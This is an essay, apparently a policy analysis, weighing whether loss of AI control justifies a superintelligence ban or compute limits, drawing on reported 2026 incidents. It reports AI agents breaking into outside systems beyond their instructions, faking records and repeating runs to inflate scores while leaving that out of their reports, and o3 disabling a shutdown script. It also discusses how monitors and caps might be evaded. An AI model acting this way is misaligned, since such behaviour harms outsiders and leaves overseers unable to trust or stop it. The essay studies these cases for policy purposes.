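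There is also good evidence that models pursue tasks past the limits they are given. The clearest comes from OpenAI, whose instructions told agents to use only one flaw. The Anthropic break-ins are weaker evidence of this, because the instructions didn't limit where the models could look. Even so, a person in Mythos 5's position would probably have stopped to ask before publishing malicious software.

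Developers can reduce this behaviour. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems in the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. But widespread use can offset these improvements. If better safeguards cut the rate at which an agent oversteps from one in 100 difficult tasks to one in 10,000, a company whose customers run 10 million such tasks would still have 1,000 cases.

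The evidence that models would resist human control is much weaker. Most worryingly, at least 20 per cent of the OpenAI agents in METR's sample showed interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7 per cent succeeded in faking small parts of them. But in every case METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI likewise found little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

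The distinction between deceiving a test's scorer and deceiving a supervisor may not last. Companies increasingly rely on AI systems to supervise other AI systems, because people cannot read millions of records. A model that learns to deceive a scorer has learned something it could use to deceive a supervisor. But faking a test result does not show that an agent would defy an order to stop.

None of these incidents directly tested whether models would resist control, so that claim remains open. Nobody told the agents to stop while they were attacking Hugging Face. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, one agent considered creating a new login and then decided to wait, and another told the rest that its login no longer worked. Anthropic's models sometimes tried to end the exercise themselves. This behavior counts slightly against resistance, but METR did not examine whether the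 agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Reporting, testing or prohibition

The incidents make a strong case for mandatory reporting. Anthropic looked for break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed one, and the victims it contacted would not otherwise have known. Voluntary disclosure also gives companies power over investigators. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, and METR acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. A legal duty to report serious incidents and admit investigators would reduce that power. There is also an international reason for such a duty, because an agent being tested in one country can take data from a company in another, whose government has no authority over the developer.

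These incidents make a weaker case for mandatory testing, because most of them happened during tests. A law that only required more hacking tests could cause more break-ins. Testing also didn't reliably reveal the problem, since Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The incidents do support rules requiring companies to have outsiders verify that test environments are isolated, monitor tests live, and tell agents clearly which systems they may attack. Anthropic believes its own break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

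Aguirre asks for licensing, legal liability for companies and executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. Licensing and liability fit the evidence well, because the incidents harmed outsiders who had no say in the tests. The incidents also give some support to limits on recursive self-improvement. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model gained administrator control of part of the company's research computing. A developer that lets agents conduct AI research gives them access to systems like these, and OpenAI could not keep the agents out even when it meant to.

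The incidents give less support to a prohibition on superintelligence. They strengthen one of its premises, that developers cannot reliably give a model the goals they intend, but they are little evidence of whether people could stop a far more capable system, because people did stop these agents once they knew what was happening. The limits in the earlier example broke even at a risk of catastrophe of about 3.3 per cent, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent would have to more than triple that estimate before the limits became worthwhile. The incidents are a reason to raise the estimate, but it is hard to justify tripling it on this evidence alone, because none of the agents is known to have defied a person who tried to stop it.

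## Whether loss of control is a speculative premise

Even after the 2026 incidents, many critics call loss of control a speculative reason for a treaty. They may mean that nobody has observed it, that nobody can test for it, or that it is improbable. A critic can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

In a July essay for Persuasion replying to Miotti, Jerry Kaplan argues that intelligence is not one measurable quantity, that self-improvement levels off, and that machines have no goals of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of what advocates say about AI's potential but think people can keep control of it.

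### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kaplan considers intelligence a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue. He relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed in 1983 that people have several kinds of intelligence, including linguistic, spatial, musical and interpersonal. A chatbot can pass a bar exam, which largely tests recall, without being competent to practise law. Kaplan argues that if there is no common scale of intelligence, it makes no sense to warn that AI will soon overtake people.

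Superintelligence is usually defined as AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, which does not require a common scale of intelligence. A system that did better than people at every one of Gardner's kinds of intelligence would rank higher under any weighting. The weights matter only while AI is better at some things and worse at others. That is still the case, so Kaplan is right that present comparisons depend on what one counts.

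AI developers have run into the same difficulty. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that companies track perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. But in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) notes on Anthropic's behalf that pretraining loss does not reflect that stage.

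Models are also good at some parts of a job and poor at others. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers.

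All this supports Jerry Kaplan's view of intelligence, but it is less reassuring about control. Whether people could lose control of a system depends on whether it has particular abilities, such as breaking into computers, copying itself and deceiving a supervisor. Researchers can test each of these without a theory of intelligence, and a system with poor judgement about research questions might still be excellent at hacking. Kaplan's objection is more of a problem for anyone who has to define superintelligence in a treaty.

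### Whether self-improvement levels off

Kaplan thinks machines that program themselves are not new, because computers have translated one programming language into another for decades. He also thinks improvement always reaches a limit. He could cut a web browser's loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth of a second, but no browser can fetch a page before someone asks for it.

But a program that translates code does not decide what is worth trying next, which is the part of research that AI would have to take over. Every process has a limit, but it matters where that limit is. Kaplan's browser gets 100 times faster before he stops.

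Suppose each round of self-improvement adds a fixed fraction *r* of what the previous round added. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − *r*) times the first round's gain, so progress levels off at twice the first gain when *r* is 0.5 and at ten times when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, progress continues until something else runs out, such as chips or electricity. An advocate of limits can accept that improvement would level off, as long as they think it would do so well above human ability.

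Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps:

1. More capable AI does more research work.
2. The extra work adds to the total research effort, even if the supply of chips stays the same.
3. The extra effort produces more capable AI.

Progress accelerates only if the three steps together produce more than went into them. Davidson thinks AI has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of chips for experiments, which rules out the most sceptical view of the second step. A shortage could still slow research later, and he considers an explosion in AI capability "far from inevitable".

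Three studies from the autumn of 2026 bear on different parts of this loop. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. Each model worked on up to eight open-ended problems, such as selecting the data for training a language model. It proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem and up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. The best human attempt at each problem was the standard for judging the models.

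Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a small improvement was real or due to chance. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, to make them more like ordinary research, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. With only four problems, that drop could be due to chance.

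Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. They also found none among about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs. None of the human experts' submissions had a new component either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to invent much.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique, with 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with SDPO, a recent human technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Sol seems to have copied older methods. Fable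 5's technique did not help. Newer models that had probably memorised the SDPO paper still could not match SDPO's improvement, and neither could Fable 5 when researchers gave it the text. The test covers only one invention, so it cannot show how models would do on an easier one.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the overall pace of progress, using OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the same sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

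AI may not have caused the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then caught up. In March, OpenAI's president described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, loss should soon go back to falling more slowly. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous blogger, has a similar explanation for the faster gains on the capability index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to have helped much. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and the blogger suspects that the same technique was responsible.

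Faster experiments would not speed up everything else either. If choosing and running experiments takes up half of a research project, making that half 2.3 times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. However, the other half might also speed up. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the chance that better choice of experiments alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that frontier research would speed up at the same rate as their small, well-defined problems.

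AI clearly speeds up research where success is easy to score, but no one has yet shown that it can supply the new ideas. The studies do not settle whether self-improvement would become a runaway process. Kaplan is surely right that it would level off eventually, but he gives no reason to think it would do so before people lost control.

### Whether machines need goals of their own

Kaplan also argues that computers have no intentions beyond their instructions. He expects a superintelligent system to wait for input, and he would call any other behavior a bug.

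Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long made a similar argument. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave humans this drive, they wrote, but machines have no reason to acquire it. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." He also thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of how the physical world works. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds AI with such "world models". To control these systems, he would design them so that every plan they make has to satisfy fixed guardrails.

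AI's mathematical results in 2026 make it harder to believe that language models are a dead end, though proving theorems requires little knowledge of the physical world. If LeCun is right about their limits, superintelligence is probably further away. But the guardrails he proposes work only if developers can specify them correctly and make the system follow them, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that developers can do this.

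An AI system can do harm without wanting to dominate. Developers cannot measure everything they want from a model, so they reward what they can measure, such as passing a test. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including unintended shortcuts. When the trained model meets an obstacle, such as a missing password, some of the plans it considers will bypass it, and a more capable model can find more such plans. Unless its training or instructions lead it to reject them, the model may choose one. Being switched off before it finishes a task is also an obstacle, so the model may try to prevent that in the same way.

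Kaplan's concession about bugs therefore matters more than he suggests. When a system fails to do what people intended, he calls it a bug and advocates of binding limits call it misalignment. They could agree with him that machines want nothing and still fear that developers will not find and fix such a bug before a system is powerful enough for it to cause a disaster.

There is plenty of evidence that models take shortcuts. METR (2026) reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication and had no interest in exaggerating the finding, which makes it more credible.

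In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Kaplan argues that people can now understand AI better because they can read its reasoning, and they could in this case, but the records helped only because somebody checked them.

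Using other AI agents to check the work would not necessarily help, because agents can influence one another, as OpenAI's did through their message board. Suppose three agents each cheat 2 per cent of the time. If they act independently, all three will cheat about eight times in a million. If instead the first cheats 2 per cent of the time, and each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of copying it when it does, all three will cheat about five times in a thousand, or more than 600 times as often. These figures are invented, and agents asked to watch for cheating might resist it better than agents doing the same task. Even so, adding more AI supervisors may not make a system much safer.

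Cheating on a task falls well short of resisting a person. The best-known direct test of resistance comes from the nonprofit Palisade Research, which in 2025 gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the script in seven. The large drop suggests that o3 was mostly trying to finish the problems and was unsure which instruction took priority. That fits Kaplan's view that models have no will to survive, but the test also shows that an ordinary task can lead a model to interfere with its own shutdown.

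### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because new methods have to become products, which people and organisations then have to learn to use. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is trivial. They reject the idea of a sudden jump and consider the usual conception of "superintelligence" incoherent.

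Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more power than their ancestors did because they have better technology, not better brains. A capable AI system's power is likewise limited by its access to money, machines and people's cooperation. Advocates of a prohibition tend to assume that nobody could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they try to limit capability or make the system's goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

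Narayanan and Kapoor think there are many ways to control AI besides alignment and having a person approve every action. Companies can audit and monitor a system, give it only the access its task requires, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it when something goes wrong. Engineers already use such methods in other fields, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They also doubt that a company would give great power to a system that badly misread its instructions, because the system would first have failed at less important tasks.

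For risks that remain, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience (making society better able to withstand and recover from harm) to non-proliferation (keeping powerful AI in few hands). They think non-proliferation would be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that relying on a few developers would create single points of failure. A model's developer often cannot tell what a user intends. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketing department or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences at the point of attack, such as email filters.

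Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption works much better for jobs and economic growth than for loss of control. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* points out that a technology is not normal just because its effects are gradual. Companies can use a powerful system inside their own laboratories long before anyone else adopts it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, probably correctly, that restricted access and better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI knew about these methods and had good reason to use them well.

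Resilience can help a society recover from a wave of cyberattacks, but not from a catastrophe that kills everyone. It may still make such a catastrophe less likely, because well-defended computers are harder for a rogue system to take over. In the earlier example, limits broke even at a risk of about 3.3 per cent. If better defences cut someone's estimate from 6 per cent to 3, those limits would no longer be worthwhile, though they would be for someone who started at 10 per cent and made the same reduction.

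### What changed in 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep most of this view but give more weight to rapid progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence and alignment as only one of several defences society needs. The essay also announces a research organisation that will study recursive self-improvement and what slows AI's effects on society.

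Kapoor and colleagues place their position between two others. The first is held by people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, a group that they say includes some of the industry's harshest critics, who focus on slowing capabilities. The second is held by people who want to preserve existing institutions and limit AI use. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but they want to use it to reform institutions, for example by speeding up drug trials.

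Some researchers take automated AI research seriously because they disagree with most forecasts of it and want to test those forecasts. Most tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trial, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat such trials with newer models to get early warning of self-improvement.

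This makes part of the dispute easier to settle. An advocate of limits and a sceptic could agree now on what would count as an AI system conducting research by itself, and check every few months whether one had done it. They would still disagree about what to do next, because sceptics such as Kapoor and colleagues would look first to better defences and stronger institutions.

### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

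Kaplan thinks predictions of an apocalypse distract people from regulating AI sensibly. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer suing AI companies over copyright, similarly argues in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios frighten people without leading to realistic policy. He thinks a catastrophe is much more likely to come from failed alignment than from a malicious machine. He accepts that AI systems are already breaking out of their containers, so he objects more to how people describe the danger than to the claim that it exists.

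In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported on survey experiments with more than 10,000 people that tested whether warnings about human extinction from AI distract people from its present harms. Those who read about the extinction risk did not become less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation, which most of them considered more urgent. This is good evidence about public opinion, but little evidence about legislators, who have limited time, or companies, which might prefer debating the distant future to being sued now.

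The complaint would justify more attention to present harms, but it does not show that the larger danger is unreal. Conversely, someone who finds Narayanan and Kapoor convincing about superintelligence still has good reason to regulate existing products. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, observes that their argument does not extend to laws against harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

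### Unobserved, untestable or improbable

The premises behind loss of control are speculative to different degrees.

| Premise | Has anyone observed it? | Can anyone test it in advance? | Is it improbable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks | Only on some tasks | Yes, task by task | Hard to maintain after the progress of 2026 |
| AI research by AI leads far beyond human ability | Only some speeding up of research | Partly, by measuring the speed-up | Disputed |
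| AI systems pursue tasks past the limits people set | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI systems would resist being stopped | Only in artificial tests | Partly | Disputed |
| People could not regain control | No | Only in small-scale trials | Disputed |

The premises about resistance and regaining control are the hardest to test. A system might obey in every trial because it was safe, or because it had worked out that resistance would not yet succeed. Critics are right to object when advocates treat disobedience as evidence of danger and obedience as evidence of concealment, because then no result could count against the premise. Advocates can avoid this by saying in advance what would change their minds. For example, they might become less worried if some researchers trained models to hide a dangerous goal and others found the goal every time, using methods that would also work on more capable models.

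In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to the tone of the whole debate, calling sweeping predictions about artificial general intelligence "speculative non-fiction". That is fair criticism of anyone who describes the 2030s in confident detail, but the case for a treaty requires only a serious possibility of disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor define a speculative risk more exactly, as one that further research could show to be zero. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and within weeks new observations had all but ruled out an impact. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because nobody doubts that it could happen and no amount of research will reduce the chance to zero. Catastrophic misalignment is speculative by this definition,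 so Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on reducing the uncertainty before taking drastic measures.

Policy can rest on something nobody has observed. Governments have spent decades trying to prevent an all-out nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, though one has never happened. But nobody has evidence about superintelligence comparable to what those governments had about nuclear war. They had seen what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they knew that rival states had both the weapons and plans to use them.

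The situation in 1939 is a closer comparison. Physicists had split uranium atoms in the laboratory, and some feared that a bomb was possible, but nobody had built one or knew how much uranium it would take. Some physicists tried to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing relevant results. The American government first granted only $6,000 for research, then spent far more once calculations and experiments had made a bomb look feasible. A government can act in the same way on AI, taking less demanding precautions while the main premises are unobserved and more demanding ones as tests support them.

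As with Carlsmith's proposal to build the brakes first, this works only if the evidence arrives in time. Astronomers knew the date the asteroid might hit, so they could safely keep observing it for a few more weeks. Governments have no such date for superintelligence, so they would need to agree on triggers beforehand.

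## Whether the limits could be defined and enforced, and at what cost

The less effective and more costly the limits are, the surer governments need to be of the danger. The limits in the earlier example broke even at a risk of about 3.3 per cent. If cheating halved the share of the risk that the limits removed and a clumsy definition doubled their cost, they would break even at about 13 per cent.

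A limit on AI first needs a definition that covers dangerous systems without blocking useful ones. Jerry Kaplan argues in his Persuasion essay that a ban on superintelligence fails at this step because no clear test separates superintelligence from current AI. He thinks the only effective ban would stop all related research and take the leading models off the market.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 shows how hard it is to write a legal definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers AI that somebody could easily modify to reach that level, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who tried to get round the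 ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". Developers of other advanced AI would have to pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and would then need its approval to deploy their systems, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

This definition is much broader than the Future of Life Institute's, which requires AI to beat all humans at nearly everything. It also doesn't specify which humans AI must be compared with. Today's models already match an ordinary adult at a broad range of written tasks, so the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) is a plausible reading of the law. A court might interpret the law more narrowly, but the threat of prison would deter most companies from testing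 it.

An earlier Senate bill defines superintelligence more narrowly. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a superintelligence would have to operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. The bill uses this definition mainly to tell officials what to assess, so a vague boundary would do less harm there than in a criminal law.

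Sanders and Casar also target "dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. In their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of these abilities, while MeriTalk reported that the bill would prohibit systems that have them. Officials could test for each ability without defining superintelligence. But any AI agent that can manage a computer can probably stop another program, including one meant to shut it down. A ban on the ability to subvert shutdown would therefore cover ordinary programming agents.

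A ban on the tendency to resist shutdown would be more precise, but whether a model complied would depend on how it was tested. In Palisade's experiment, o3 disabled the shutdown script far less often when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Hacking is unauthorised only if the target's owner has not agreed to it, so a developer that removed a model's hacking skill would also stop defenders from using the model to find flaws in their own systems.

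### Compute and recursive self-improvement

A cap on training compute avoids most of these disputes, because inspectors only have to count operations. The cap fails if developers find ways to build a dangerous model with less compute, or if governments set it so low that it blocks harmless models.

Limits could also apply to an activity, such as recursive self-improvement. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute wants governments to press companies to limit it immediately, until researchers have made it safe (Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*). Casar called a ban on it a priority for the next Congress. But AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, so a ban on any contribution by AI would stop a lot of ordinary programming. A ban on self-improvement without human oversight would be less disruptive, but a company could comply by having an employee approve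 changes that nobody understood.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to specify which work makes AI more capable. They wanted a definition that experts could apply consistently and that companies could not evade by relabelling their projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but it would discourage safety research. They concluded that the boundaries were too fuzzy for an exact classification. They preferred restricting some harmless work to missing dangerous work, and their definition largely leaves out activities that need little compute.

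With such a definition, auditors could measure how much of a company's compute goes towards improving AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example in which a company cuts that share from 64 per cent to 19 and uses the rest mostly to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capability by a year, which they don't consider enough by itself. A cap on the share also allows more compute for improving AI as a company grows. If the company in the example tripled its compute, 19 per cent of the new total would equal 57 per cent of the old one, nearly as much as it used before the cut.

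### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting the gap between AI and human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* cites human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

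Altman and Brockman want these limits even if researchers solve alignment, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Someone optimistic about alignment could therefore still support a limit on superintelligence.

They use perplexity as their measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But a perplexity score cannot show how far ahead of people a model is, because a person who is worse than the model at guessing the next word may still be a better scientist.

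Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested the measure eight days earlier, expected new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If he was using natural logarithms, a model at that level is about as uncertain as it would be between two equally likely options. At the rate OpenAI's scores have improved since February, its models would cross that whole range in about seven weeks, so small differences in measurement matter a great deal.

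Companies also split text into different numbers of tokens, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 70. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first scores 0.70 per token and the second about 0.54, which makes the second appear far more advanced. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct, and they are probably right, since dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove the difference in this example.

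Deliberate manipulation would be harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to text that does occur. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could be subtler. Suppose one token in 100 is of a particular kind, and a company trains its model to give such tokens a probability of one in a million instead of one in two. Log-perplexity would rise by about 0.13, enough to hide ten months of progress at this year's rate. Auditors would have to read the training code and retrain the model to find out what it could really do.

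Jared Kaplan replied on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. He considers the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Because it leaves out reinforcement learning, a limit based on it would give companies a reason to rely more on that stage of training. That shift would be a serious drawback, because OpenAI found that rewarding successful shortcuts had encouraged its agents to cheat. Companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods, as Lorica notes.

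Larsen and colleagues think further training may be enough to turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers. They would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, since companies could improve the standard later. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers perplexity much better than compute alone, because much of the recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

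Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, but their proposal is not binding. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say what the first limit would be, who would carry out inspections or what the penalties would be. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". On the day they published the proposal, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for legislation and said his company was delaying its next models by at least six weeks. These pauses show that leading companies can stop for a while, but not whether rivals would stop too.

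### Chips and data centres

To enforce a treaty limiting compute, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC. Scher and colleagues propose tracking each new chip from the factory and looking for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and short-notice inspections.

Jerry Kaplan objects that a large data centre might be used to mine bitcoin, process shopping orders or stream films. He compares treating any large data centre as a superintelligence project to assuming that every speedboat off South America carries drugs. This is a good objection to relying on satellite images, which show a building but not what its computers are doing. It is weaker against inspections on the ground, because an inspector can see whether the racks hold thousands of specialised AI chips,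 which a company would not need to process shopping orders.

The same AI chips can train a new model or run an existing one. To tell the difference, Scher and colleagues propose first giving inspectors continuous physical access, and later relying on tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips. Software could also check for patterns in power and memory use. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish, since much of it consists of running a model and scoring its answers. The necessary hardware is not ready, and in September Brakel urged governments to invest in it so that the United States and China could eventually make a deal.

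### How better algorithms erode a compute cap

Even perfect monitoring of large data centres would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that needs three times the permitted compute this year would fit under the cap next year. The states would have to either keep lowering the cap, which would affect more and more harmless uses, or restrict the research itself.

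*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a research ban. It cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s at full speed could do that much computation in about 35 hours. MIRI's draft agreement would leave both a cluster and a training run of that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

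However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers usually need more compute to find out which are useful. Inspectors could review the code for every large training run and look for unfamiliar methods. A company that made a discovery on hidden chips would then struggle to use it in a declared data centre. These inspections would not stop a government that has a large secret data centre, and Scher considers this the hardest problem.

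Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a research ban, many with precedents in other fields.

| Method | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | An American financial regulator has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010 | Somebody inside has to come forward |
| Short-notice inspections of any site | Chemical Weapons Convention, though no member has yet used this right | Inspectors need to know where to look |
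| Full-time auditors inside AI companies | Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978 | Auditors see only declared projects |
| AI systems that review companies' code | Automated checks for bugs and security flaws | Developers might trick the reviewer or withhold code |
| Chips that run only approved models | Copy protection for films and music | Copy protection has a poor record |

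Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most useful against secret projects. He estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor. He also expects that criminal penalties would cut research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If research fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given capability would fall only threefold in ten years, compared with about 59,000-fold without a ban. It would probably fall further than that, because the remaining researchers would concentrate on the most promising ideas.

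Automated research could make whistleblowers less likely to expose a secret project. Suppose a project employs 200 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 87 per cent. If AI agents did most of the work and only ten people knew, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Governments could monitor AI agents more intensively than people without violating anyone's privacy, but only on chips they had found. A research ban is therefore easier to verify if it begins before AI can do most of the research.

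One of Scher's suggestions is to prevent developers from building such AI at all, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of a model's training data. That would make future models worse at programming, one of their most valuable uses. He remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

### Whether a pause would backfire

In September 2023, critics of that year's open letter calling for a pause argued that a pause would leave safety researchers studying only GPT-4 and weaker models, drive other research underground or abroad, and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

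The objection about safety research is weaker now. Researchers would have much more to work on during a pause, because they can study models far more capable than GPT-4 that cheat, exploit flaws and break out of tests. The critics also thought GPT-4 was already well aligned and that training would probably remove any hidden plan to cause harm. The 2026 incidents show that training can reinforce behaviour that developers do not want, though they do not show that any model had such a plan.

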